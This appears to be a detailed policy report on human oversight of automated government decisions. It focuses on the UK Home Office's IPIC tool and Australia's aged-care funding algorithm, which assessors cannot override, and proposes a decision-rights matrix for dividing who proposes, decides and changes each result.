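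In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make that person's involvement meaningful, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

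Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because a reviewer who sees the software's output first judges the case with that answer in mind. It would help if reviewers formed a preliminary view before seeing the output, but this takes longer and loses some of the savings that justified the software.

The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body, none of which has become law. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government had made no commitments by the deadline for its response.

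In its TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists 12 assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. One is that operators have the authority to decide, and another is that they have appropriate mechanisms to override the system. Either assumption can fail on its own. For example, an operator may have the legal authority to decide but no way to enter a different answer. A third is that no automated decision-making takes place if a person supervises the system. Article 22A addresses a similar problem.

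TechDispatch calls oversight meaningful if it is active and improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes. That is a higher standard than the UK's. A reviewer who reads the whole file, thinks independently and has full authority is probably meaningfully involved under Article 22A, even if their changes make decisions worse on average. TechDispatch disclaims any legal interpretation, so an agency can comply with the law and still fall short of the paper's standard. To find out whether it meets that standard, the agency has to measure results as well as reviewers' working conditions.

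### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the software. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
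- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The high-risk list includes systems that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

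Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person take every decision. This covers the software side of the first question about overrides, which is whether the reviewer may change the result. A maker can comply by building a well-designed override function, even if nobody uses it.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the high-risk list. If the agreement was formally adopted, the duties will apply from that date to a benefits agency that introduces a new system. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change the design, so some older systems may lack a working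 override until 2030.

### The Home Office's immigration case tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It applies "business rules", which include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions, and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. The official accepts or rejects the recommendation.

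The best-known criticism of the tool comes from Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on internal documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. It reports that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will tend to accept, because accepting is less work.

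In a freedom of information case that the ICO decided on 11 November 2024, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). An acceptance has no effect until an official enters the action in the main casework system. The Home Office also said that it checks its data and business rules each year against a random sample.

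This reply does not address the main point. Staff can be free to reject recommendations, and even encouraged to, yet still have to explain every rejection in writing. Suppose an official handles 80 recommendations a day, of which eight are wrong, and each explanation takes four minutes. Rejecting all eight adds 32 minutes to the day compared with accepting everything. In its reply, the Home Office neither confirms nor denies that officials have to write more when they reject a recommendation than when they accept one. The claim therefore rests on Privacy International's reading of the documents, and the Home Office may have changed the screens since.

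Explanations of rejections help an agency find faulty rules. Canada's proposed duty to document overrides has the same purpose and could have the same side effect, which is that officials accept because it is quicker. An agency could keep the benefit by also requiring a short reason for a random share of acceptances, so that officials never know when accepting will be quicker.

The ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. But the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, and the ICO did not test how officials behaved. The decision also predates Article 22A, so it does not show that the tool meets the current standard.

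Under that standard, one issue is whether IPIC contributes to a significant decision. The Home Office says the tool only indicates which case to work on next and is not used to decide visa applications, removal directions or bail. Privacy International replies that the training materials mention bail conditions, returns and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens already living in the UK a right to stay. The ICO, which saw the unredacted documents, agreed with the Home Office. Even so, choosing whose case comes next can bring detention or removal closer for one person and not another. That effect is weaker than the effect of a refusal, and it isn't clear whether it is legally significant.

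If it is, the next question is whether the officials' involvement is meaningful. They have the authority and the means to reject a recommendation, so on those points IPIC is better than a system with no override. The unequal paperwork counts against it, though probably not enough on its own to make the involvement meaningless. The annual sample may show how often the business rules are wrong but, as the Home Office describes it, not how often officials notice. To measure that, the Home Office would need the officials' catch rate and false override rate, and a record of how long they spent on each case. Privacy International also says that thousands of people have had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status on their records. An official who checks a recommendation only against the same faulty record will miss the error, even if they read it carefully.

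According to Privacy International, the tool uses data about migrants' health, so Article 22B would require a specific legal justification if the recommendations feed into significant decisions and the review is not meaningful. Privacy International also says that migrants are not told about the tool, which would make it hard for them to make representations or contest a decision under Article 22C.

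Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC in August 2025. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the complaint also covers a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. This tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time on the tag, and the Home Office used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. Having to wear a tag is plainly a significant effect, so this tool may be easier to test against Article 22A than IPIC. The complaint asks the ICO to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. No outcome appears to be public.

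## Australia's aged-care assessments: an algorithm that assessors could not override

In Australia, assessors work out how much help older people need at home. Since 1 November 2025 an algorithm has set each person's level of ongoing funding, and an assessor who thinks the level is wrong cannot change it. By contrast, officials who use the Home Office's immigration tool can reject its recommendations, even if rejecting one takes longer than accepting it.

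The funding comes from Support at Home, a national programme that pays for services such as physiotherapy, cleaning and preparing meals. It has eight ongoing levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

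### How answers become a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire with 11 clinically validated instruments that the assessor uses as the case requires. One algorithm then converts the answers into a Support at Home level, a place in a separate home-support programme, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing help. A second algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home, which affects how long they wait for funding.

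The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released documents under freedom of information law that describe three layers in the funding calculation:

1. what the person can and cannot do
2. how far the help they already have meets their needs
3. "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and similar help.

Suppose two people cannot shower without help, but one lives with a daughter who helps every morning and the other lives alone. Only the second layer would distinguish between them.

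*Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based. The algorithm applies fixed rules and formulas, unlike machine learning, which derives rules from examples. The third layer consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a set weight. The Aged Care Rules 2025 contain the first two layers but not these equations, so an older person could not work out their own level from the published law.

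### From a trial to a binding result

A royal commission recommended in 2021 that Australia replace its separate aged-care assessments with a single process. The department developed the new tool in response and trialled it for three months from April 2023, collecting 22,002 assessments. It then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on.

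Taylor Fry reviewed the data but not the model that the department was building from them. It found that the depression scale and the two incontinence scales were each completed by fewer than 3% of participants (under 660 people). This is probably because few people met the criteria for those scales. Assessors also made little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

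Taylor Fry left open whether the algorithm could replace a human decision-maker. It expected further testing to inform that choice, and an important condition of its opinion was that the department remained free to keep a person in charge of the final funding decision. It also advised running a classification system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. During such a trial, an agency can compare the algorithm's levels with those that experienced assessors choose, and investigate the differences before anyone loses money because of them.

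Until November 2025, clinical assessors used their own judgement to approve home care packages, as Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* describes. The department's May 2025 guidance would still have let assessors change the algorithm's result. By mid-October, officials were preparing a much narrower rule. Under this rule, if the tool produced an ongoing level 5, the assessor had to accept it. The department scheduled a new assessment manual for release on 31 October, the day before Support at Home began, and prepared talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors.

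Before the tool went live, the department withdrew assessors' permission to use the override function for ongoing home support. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that the department removed the function, but it stayed in the software for recommending residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. Assessors had to enter a reason when they used it, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with their employers.

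The department argued that the law gave nobody discretion over the classification level. Legally, an assessment delegate, the official who approves the result after the assessment, makes the classification decision. But the Aged Care Act requires the delegate to follow the criteria and methods in the Rules, and the department concluded that rule 81-10 allows no ongoing level other than the one the tool produces.

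Paul Scarr, an opposition senator, questioned this reading in March 2026, pointing out that the user guide prohibited overrides while rule 81-10 did not mention them (Scarr, 2026, *Senate Speech*). That is a fair criticism of how the department told Parliament about the change, since the committee that examines such rules had seen nothing about a ban. But it does not establish that assessors had the power to override the algorithm. A delegate needs legal authority to depart from prescribed criteria, and a rule that does not mention overrides does not provide it.

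### What the review requests can measure

Someone who disagrees with their level has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to review it. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year, which makes the monthly rate roughly ten times as high.

The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June.

| Result | Requests | Share of 606 |
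|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Unexplained in the reported figures | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 cases in which the department either affirmed or changed the decision, it changed 132, or 59%. This high proportion is a good reason to examine the tool more closely, but it is not the tool's error rate, because the people who asked for a review were not a random sample of those assessed.

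The review figures don't measure the accuracy of assessments that nobody challenged. The department has cited more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, assessors would have completed about 117,000 in seven months, so fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review. If the department eventually changed 59% of the 989 challenged decisions, or about 583, and every unchallenged result was right, the overall error rate would be 0.5%. The same review figures would fit an error rate of just over 20% if a fifth of the unchallenged results were wrong.

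People may not ask because they are too ill, have nobody to help them, or cannot tell from the decision how the algorithm treated their answers. People who received too much funding have no reason to ask, so the requests provide almost no evidence about overpayment. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have solved their problem another way, and others may have given up.

Even when a review changes a decision, the algorithm may not have been at fault, because the assessor might have recorded the person's mobility incorrectly. Conversely, a reviewer bound by the same rules as the delegate could affirm a level that is legally correct but too low for the person's needs. To estimate the error rate, the department would need to have qualified clinicians reassess a random sample of everyone assessed, without seeing the algorithm's result.

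### The argument over consistency

As with the NDIS bill, the government's main argument is consistency. If assessors can override the algorithm's result, a person's funding depends partly on which assessor visits and perhaps on how forcefully the family argues. The department adds that a standard method is a fair way to share limited aged-care money.

According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, aged-care minister Sam Rae has defended the reforms by saying that A$4 billion was misallocated under the previous system. If that is right, human judgement caused expensive errors, and restoring the override would bring some of them back. But the figure covers only the old system, so it does not show whether the new one makes fewer mistakes.

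The department also argues that clinical judgement still matters because assessors use it when they answer the assessment questions. Its internal question-and-answer sheet from the launch included the question of how anyone could know that the algorithm would produce the correct outcome. The suggested reply was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments, that assessors used validated instruments, and that the department would keep monitoring it. None of this answers the question, because checking whether the funding levels are right requires comparing them with what people turn out to need.

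The critics quoted by Hindustan Times similarly argue that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they receive and check whether that care produces good results. They found no public evidence that the department had done this. Instead, experts used assessment answers to estimate how much support someone would need. The critics also argue that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that combining them compounds the errors. However, independent errors can partly cancel out, so the effect depends on how the errors are related. A more serious concern is their suggestion that the algorithm may systematically set funding lower than experts would, which only a direct comparison could test.

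A systematic error would undermine the argument from consistency. If the formula gives too little weight to dementia, for example, it will underfund everyone whose main difficulty is dementia. Assessors' errors are also unfair, but they are less predictable and do not all fall on the same group.

Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Like the review requests, these are cases that somebody noticed and chose to report, so they can help identify the kinds of mistakes to look for but not how common mistakes are. Several complaints concern people whose condition is deteriorating quickly, for whom a wrong priority may matter as much as a wrong funding level. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease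 who faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait despite considerable needs.

The department has attributed some wrong results to assessors. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department forbids assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then blames them for those mistakes. The department's explanation could still be true in individual cases. The department had also provided a partial remedy by allowing a delegate who found an error in an assessment to request a correction within 42 days of the decision. This does not help someone whose answers are all accurate but whose level is still too low.

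### A Senate bill and a referral route

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review. In early June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool, but *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reported that the review would not consider human oversight. The government also created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. A separate pathway for one diagnosis is quick to introduce, but people with other fast-moving illnesses would still depend on the general rules.

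Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged-care spokesperson, proposed a broader remedy. The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would let a qualified assessor change the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 would have a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had got their case wrong.

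According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors overturn a result if the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Allowing only upward changes would protect people from underfunding, but it would leave overestimates in place and could only add to the programme's cost. Even if the bill passed, the department would need the assessors' catch rate and false override rate to know whether their changes improve decisions, and nobody has published either.

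The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026. According to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it. The governing Labor Party voted against it and has a majority in the House of Representatives, which must also pass the bill before it can become law. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking the bill there.

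*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that Rae promised a different solution as the Senate voted. The government then announced a referral route for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. The assessor can refer the case to the department and can change the information entered into the tool, but Liao reports that the algorithm still determines the final funding level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people use the aged-care system, called the route sensible and asked for more detail on how people could appeal.

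Referral has some advantages over an override by the assessor. A central team sees cases from across the country, so it can treat similar ones alike and notice when a fault recurs. But referral is slower, and it depends on an already busy assessor to identify the problem and send the case on. If the team can only correct inputs, it has no remedy when the formula is wrong.

Letting assessors change the inputs but not the result creates another risk. An assessor who is convinced that someone needs level 6 might adjust answers until the tool produces it. This would be an override in practice, but the records would show an ordinary assessment. It would also contaminate the data that the department uses to refine the algorithm. No published evidence shows that assessors do this. The department could reduce the temptation by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, even though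 the algorithm's level would stand. It could then calculate how often assessors disagree with the algorithm in each type of case and identify the people most worth reassessing.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report with ten recommendations on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The second finding supports the department's reading of the Rules, but Anderson harshly criticised how the Rules came to be written that way. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department did not understand "what legal framework it was meant to create".

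One central recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. This test is wider than the Senate bill's, as Aged Care Insite describes it, because a result can be inappropriate without being too low. The recommendation would also give the power to the delegate, who already legally makes the decision. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower referral process.

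The department describes the 22,000 assessments of 2023 as a live trial, while Liao reports evidence at a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before launch. Both can be right, because the department tested the questions and later used the answers to build the algorithm. Anderson likewise concluded that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. More than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm, but adjusting a formula with data does not test the finished formula on new cases.

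The report also criticised quality control. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, summarising a Guardian article, reports that the department neither made assessment organisations comply with the quality checks in their contracts nor verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. SocialMag adds that the department made too little use of complaints in detecting faults.

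These failings weaken the government's case more than the missing override does. A fixed formula treats people consistently only if different assessors would answer the questions about the same person in the same way. If one assessor isn't trained to recognise early dementia, two people with identical needs can be placed several levels apart even though the algorithm worked as designed. A department that blames wrong results on assessors' answers has a particular duty to check that its assessors are qualified. An override would not fix this problem, because a poorly qualified assessor could use it to replace a correct result with a wrong one.

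Anderson called the tool a "technological black box", referring to what outsiders could see of it. An official, describing how the algorithm works, had written in an internal email of October 2025 that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after launch, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this information to reproduce people's results. The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One concerned explanations, review and the publication of algorithms, and the other concerned a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

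The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Anderson said that many results were inappropriate and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness. Anderson based those conclusions on complaints, the law and the department's administration. They justify an independent clinical evaluation, but its findings cannot be predicted from them.

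Ten days before the report came out, the government had announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, which is due to report in the first half of 2027. Anderson welcomed the new route but still wanted the law changed.

A Senate committee examining Support at Home also called for human override. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story, describes the committee's interim report from late November 2026. Its 19 recommendations include an immediate change in the law to let a person intervene at the point of assessment, so that older people would not have to seek a review afterwards. Delay matters in this programme because on 30 June more than 106,000 people were waiting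 for the level of help the system had already approved for them. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. In early December 2026 assessors still had no power to change a person's ongoing level of help.

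## A decision-rights matrix for the aged-care assessments, row by row

Most of the argument about Australia's aged-care tool concerns the funding level, but an assessment involves several other decisions, and different people control them. A decision-rights matrix puts these decisions side by side. An agency can build one in five steps:

1. Split the process into separate decisions.
2. Ask the same questions about each decision.
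3. Assign the rights.
4. Check that people can use their rights.
5. Settle what record an override must leave, and what would make the agency reconsider the arrangement.

### Splitting the process into decisions

The assessments involve seven decisions. The first is recording the facts, and the next three are the algorithms' results on eligibility, funding and priority. The fifth is the support plan, in which the assessor and the older person set out the person's goals and the recommended services. The sixth is the department's decision if it later reviews a result. The seventh is setting the scoring rules, which is easy to leave out because it does not belong to any one case.

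Reserving one of these decisions for an official may achieve little if an earlier step has already settled the case, as with the résumé-screening tool. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026), triage delegates, the officials who sort referrals, can now find someone ineligible for an assessment without completing triage. That person's answers never reach the funding algorithm.

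The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* describes other small steps. An assessor can start with answers copied from triage or an earlier assessment, and confirms each page by ticking a box. After accepting a funding level, the assessor selects whether the person is seeking services. Choosing "not seeking services" removes any existing request for home support, so a mistake in that field could harm the person as much as a wrong priority score.

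Sometimes the automated step is the whole decision. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) summarises an investigation into Australian welfare payments that computers cancelled without considering jobseekers' circumstances.

Small errors also accumulate. If a file passes through ten steps that are each right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one file in ten would contain a mistake by the time a delegate opened it (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%).

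The matrix can deal with this by giving a step its own row if the step can end the case, change the funding or the waiting time, or settle a fact that nobody will check again. Triage and the "seeking services" field both meet this test. The tables below cover only the seven main decisions, but a working version should add those two. It also helps to ask which results are still possible when the file reaches each official, because a delegate approving an ongoing funding level usually has only one.

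### Seven questions about each decision

The questions concern legal power, discretion, severity, reversibility, facts that the system cannot see, volume and time.

The matrix starts with legal power and discretion because they limit every later choice. Blackwood (2025) explains in *Dot points on override*, an internal email from the department, that delegates approve access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and set classification levels under section 78. The department reads section 78 as giving delegates no discretion over the level. The support plan allows more judgement, although SocialMag notes that the software's result limits which services officials can approve.

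How severe and reversible an error is helps determine whether someone must check the result before it takes effect. An error of one funding level changes a person's funding by at least A$5,300 a year. The department can raise the level later, but it cannot provide the help the person has already missed. A wrong priority can be even harder to correct if the person's illness is advancing. An unsuitable service in a support plan is usually easier to replace, so that row can rely more on later correction.

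The questionnaire's limits suggest that assessors should have a say. Many of its answers are preset, and it accepts at most ten health conditions. An assessor may notice that someone plays down their difficulties out of pride, or that two manageable problems together make living alone dangerous. The assessor can reflect some of this in the answers, but the rest goes unrecorded unless the process provides a place for it.

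How much checking is practical depends on the number of assessments and the time each check takes. Assessors complete more than 200,000 assessments a year. An extra half-hour on each would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 full-time jobs at 1,650 hours a year. If assessors instead disputed 5% of results and each dispute took an hour, that would take 10,000 hours, or about six jobs. The half-hour, the hour and the 5% are assumptions, but a right to change disputed results should require far less staff time than rechecking every assessment.

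### Who holds each right now

The table shows the allocation of decision rights in force since November 2025, including changes made in mid-2026. The rights to propose, decide, change and stop each have a column. Review and amendment of the rules have their own rows because each is a decision with its own procedure.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who may change the result | Who may stop it or send it back |
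|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recorded | Assessor, sometimes from pre-filled answers | Assessor | Assessor, until the assessment is final | Assessor may cancel; delegate may return it |
| Eligibility for ongoing home support | Algorithm | Delegate, following the Rules | Nobody may change "ineligible" to ongoing help | Delegate may return the assessment |
| Funding level | Algorithm | Delegate, following the Rules | Nobody, except to preserve a transferred client's existing level | Delegate may return the assessment; assessor may refer a complex case |
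| Priority | Second algorithm | Delegate, following the Rules | Nobody | Delegate may return the assessment |
| Support plan | Assessor, with the older person | Delegate approves the services | Assessor, if the delegate returns the plan | Delegate |
| Review of a result | Older person or registered supporter | Department | Department | Older person may withdraw |
| Scoring rules | Department | Minister makes the Rules; department sets the formulas outside them | Minister or department | Parliament, by passing a law |

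The algorithm also limits the overrides that assessors still have. They may recommend the Restorative Care Pathway, which provides short-term help, even for someone the algorithm found ineligible for ongoing help. But the Rules do not allow restorative care for anyone the algorithm places in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Program.

People who transferred from the old home care packages are protected if the tool recommends a lower level. For example, if it recommends level 2 for someone on the old level 3, the system keeps them on level 3 when the assessor accepts the result. This fixed rule treats everyone in that position alike, but it means the algorithm's recommendation does not always determine funding.

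The funding row also explains some of the anger about blame. The assessor is responsible for the facts and the delegate is legally responsible for the funding level, but neither can correct a bad formula.

### Checking that people can use their rights

A right is usable if the software has a function for it and the official has enough time, information and protection to exercise it. In the funding row, the software has an override function that assessors have no right to use. Liao reported that the department had removed the override for ongoing levels, but according to the department's portal guide, the software still allows an assessor to change one ongoing level to another. The department tells assessors not to make this change and tells delegates not to approve it, and the override screen displays a warning.

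This arrangement is risky because a busy delegate could approve a change that the department considers unlawful. But the department would need less new software if Parliament restored the right.

The delegate also has the right to return an assessment, and the June 2026 assessment manual added guidance on returning both the assessment and the support plan for amendment. Returns need care. The portal normally shows the algorithm's result only after the assessor has locked the answers, which makes it harder to adjust them to reach a particular level. When a delegate returns an assessment, the assessor can edit the answers already knowing the level.

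The matrix is most open to criticism because it can list rights that nobody has time to use. Suppose a delegate has to approve 60 assessments in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. That leaves seven and a half minutes for each, and returning one means explaining the problem and rereading the file later. Most delegates would approve anything that was not obviously wrong.

An agency can check for decision rights that exist only on paper by recording how many times officials used each right in the past three months and how many different officials did so. It should investigate any zero, which could mean that there was nothing to correct or that nobody had time to look. The agency should also send a dummy case through the whole process. If a delegate returns the case but the assessor never receives it, the delegate's right to return cases does not work in practice.

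Assessors and delegates also need to know how the tool reached its result, and the department published information about the funding algorithm only in October 2026. They need protection when they override the tool, too. The department monitors assessment organisations' use of overrides as part of managing their contracts, which makes sense while most overrides are forbidden. If the law allowed more overrides, counting them could discourage good ones, so the department should then look at the reasons and results instead.

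### What an override should leave behind

To record an override, an assessor must enter the new outcome, a reason and a description of the reason. The reasons for choosing restorative care include "Delay/prevent ongoing services" and "Other". In the guide's sample screen for an end-of-life override, the description is "EOL". That may be enough when the pathway explains the change, but a description that short would not show why an assessor had rejected a funding level.

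A fuller record would contain:

- the system output, the answers behind it and the version of the scoring rules
- the changed result and the position of the official who decided it
- the particular fact that the output missed or misjudged
- the date the change reached the payment or the waiting list
- the result of any later reassessment.

Agencies are most likely to omit the last two entries, because someone has to add them after the case has closed. Without these entries, an agency can count overrides but cannot tell whether those overrides reached people or improved anything.

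Each row also needs an event that makes the agency reconsider who holds the decision rights. Suggested events for the aged-care matrix are below, along with any additional entries the record needs.

| Decision | Additional record | Event that reopens the row |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recorded | Answers before and after a return | Nearly all returned assessments come back with a higher level |
| Eligibility | Help the person receives after a refusal | Many people found ineligible soon enter hospital or residential care |
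| Funding level | Level the assessor would have chosen | Assessors often disagree with the algorithm about one condition |
| Priority | Days between assessment and help | People with one diagnosis repeatedly deteriorate while waiting |
| Support plan | Services requested but not approved | Delegates return an unusual share of plans |
| Review | Whether the facts or the formula caused the error | Reviewers repeatedly find the same error |
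| Scoring rules | Test results for each version | Any change to the formula, the Rules or the Act |

The first event would suggest, but not prove, that assessors are using returns as a hidden override. Delegates may instead be better at spotting answers that understate someone's needs. Comparing the old and new answers with the assessor's notes would help to distinguish between these explanations.

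A change in the law should prompt a review of every row it affects, because a matrix that was accurate at launch can end up listing powers that nobody has any more. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), a media release about the welfare cancellations, urged all agencies to keep automated decisions aligned with law and policy and to keep testing them.

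### An illustration based on the Ombudsman's recommendation

The next table illustrates how the Ombudsman's recommendation might work. As EconoTimes describes the recommendation, a delegate could replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Most of the other details are suggestions.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who may change the result | Who may stop it or send it back |
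|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recorded | As now | As now | As now | As now |
| Eligibility | Algorithm and assessor, separately | Clinical delegate | Clinical delegate, on the Ombudsman's two grounds | Delegate may hold the decision to get advice |
| Funding level | Algorithm and assessor, separately | Clinical delegate | Clinical delegate, on the same grounds | Delegate may hold the decision to get advice |
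| Priority | Algorithm and assessor, separately | Clinical delegate, within two working days if the case is urgent | Clinical delegate, on the same grounds | Delegate may apply a temporary higher priority |
| Support plan | As now | As now | As now | As now |
| Review | As now | Department, using someone new to the case | Reviewer, on the same grounds as a delegate | As now |
| Scoring rules | Department, after consultation and testing | As now | As now | A named senior official may suspend the algorithm for an affected group |

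The largest difference is that a delegate could approve something other than the algorithm's result. News reports differ on who should have this power. Orange City Life refers to assessors, as does HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) in its account of the opposition's bill. The assessor has met the older person and is likely to know more about them, but the delegate is further from any family pressure and is already the legal decision-maker.

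The illustration uses both by having the assessor propose a level and the delegate decide. Fama and Jensen described this separation of proposing from approving in companies. But a delegate who has never met the person may reject a sound proposal, so delegates should have to give reasons for rejecting a proposal as well as for accepting one.

The manual distinguishes clinical from non-clinical assessment delegates. A clinical delegate should judge whether a result is clinically inappropriate, because only someone with clinical training can sensibly do so. The manual also bars learner assessors from becoming delegates until they finish their mandatory training, which implies that a trained assessor can hold both positions, but the same person should not act as assessor and delegate in one case. The department would also have to check people's qualifications, which, according to UA.News, it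 had not done for all assessors.

Assessors would record their own choice of level before seeing the algorithm's. The portal already withholds the algorithm's result until the answers are final, so this change might need only one more field. Assessors would need clear guidance on what each level is meant to cover, or their choices would mostly be guesswork.

The priority row has a deadline because a correct decision can come too late to help. The two-day limit is arbitrary, and the department would have to set one that its staff could meet. A temporary higher priority would protect the person in the meantime, but if it proved unnecessary, others would have been moved down the queue for no reason.

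Reviewers would get the same grounds as delegates, so they would not have to confirm a level they considered clinically wrong. Funding could go down as well as up, because a level that is too high may also be inappropriate. The person should have a chance to respond before any reduction takes effect.

The department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override at the start of the current system, according to Senate hearing evidence reported by Aged Care Guide. The illustration's scoring-rules row would therefore require the department to consult them, and would let a named official stop using the algorithm for a group if it was producing bad results for them. The government did something similar for people with motor neurone disease, but only after repeated errors.

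This arrangement does not guarantee better decisions. Delegates might raise the funding of people whose families argue well and miss people who have nobody to speak for them. The department should therefore try it in a few regions first, and compare independent clinical reassessments from those regions with reassessments from the rest of the country.

### How companies, Singapore and engineers divide decisions

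*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, proposes a simpler matrix based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (the consequences of a mistake).

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns | Consequential: automate within limits, with people handling exceptions |
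| High ambiguity | Exploratory: experiment with AI, with people monitoring | Strategic: people lead and AI supports them |

The scheme makes the disagreement over aged care clear. Both sides would probably call the funding level high-risk, but they differ on how ambiguous the decision is. The government treats it as a low-ambiguity decision that consistent rules can settle, which makes it "consequential". Critics think the assessment answers leave room for several reasonable judgements, which makes it "strategic" and puts people in the lead. The matrix can't resolve this dispute, because who is right depends on how well the answers predict people's needs.

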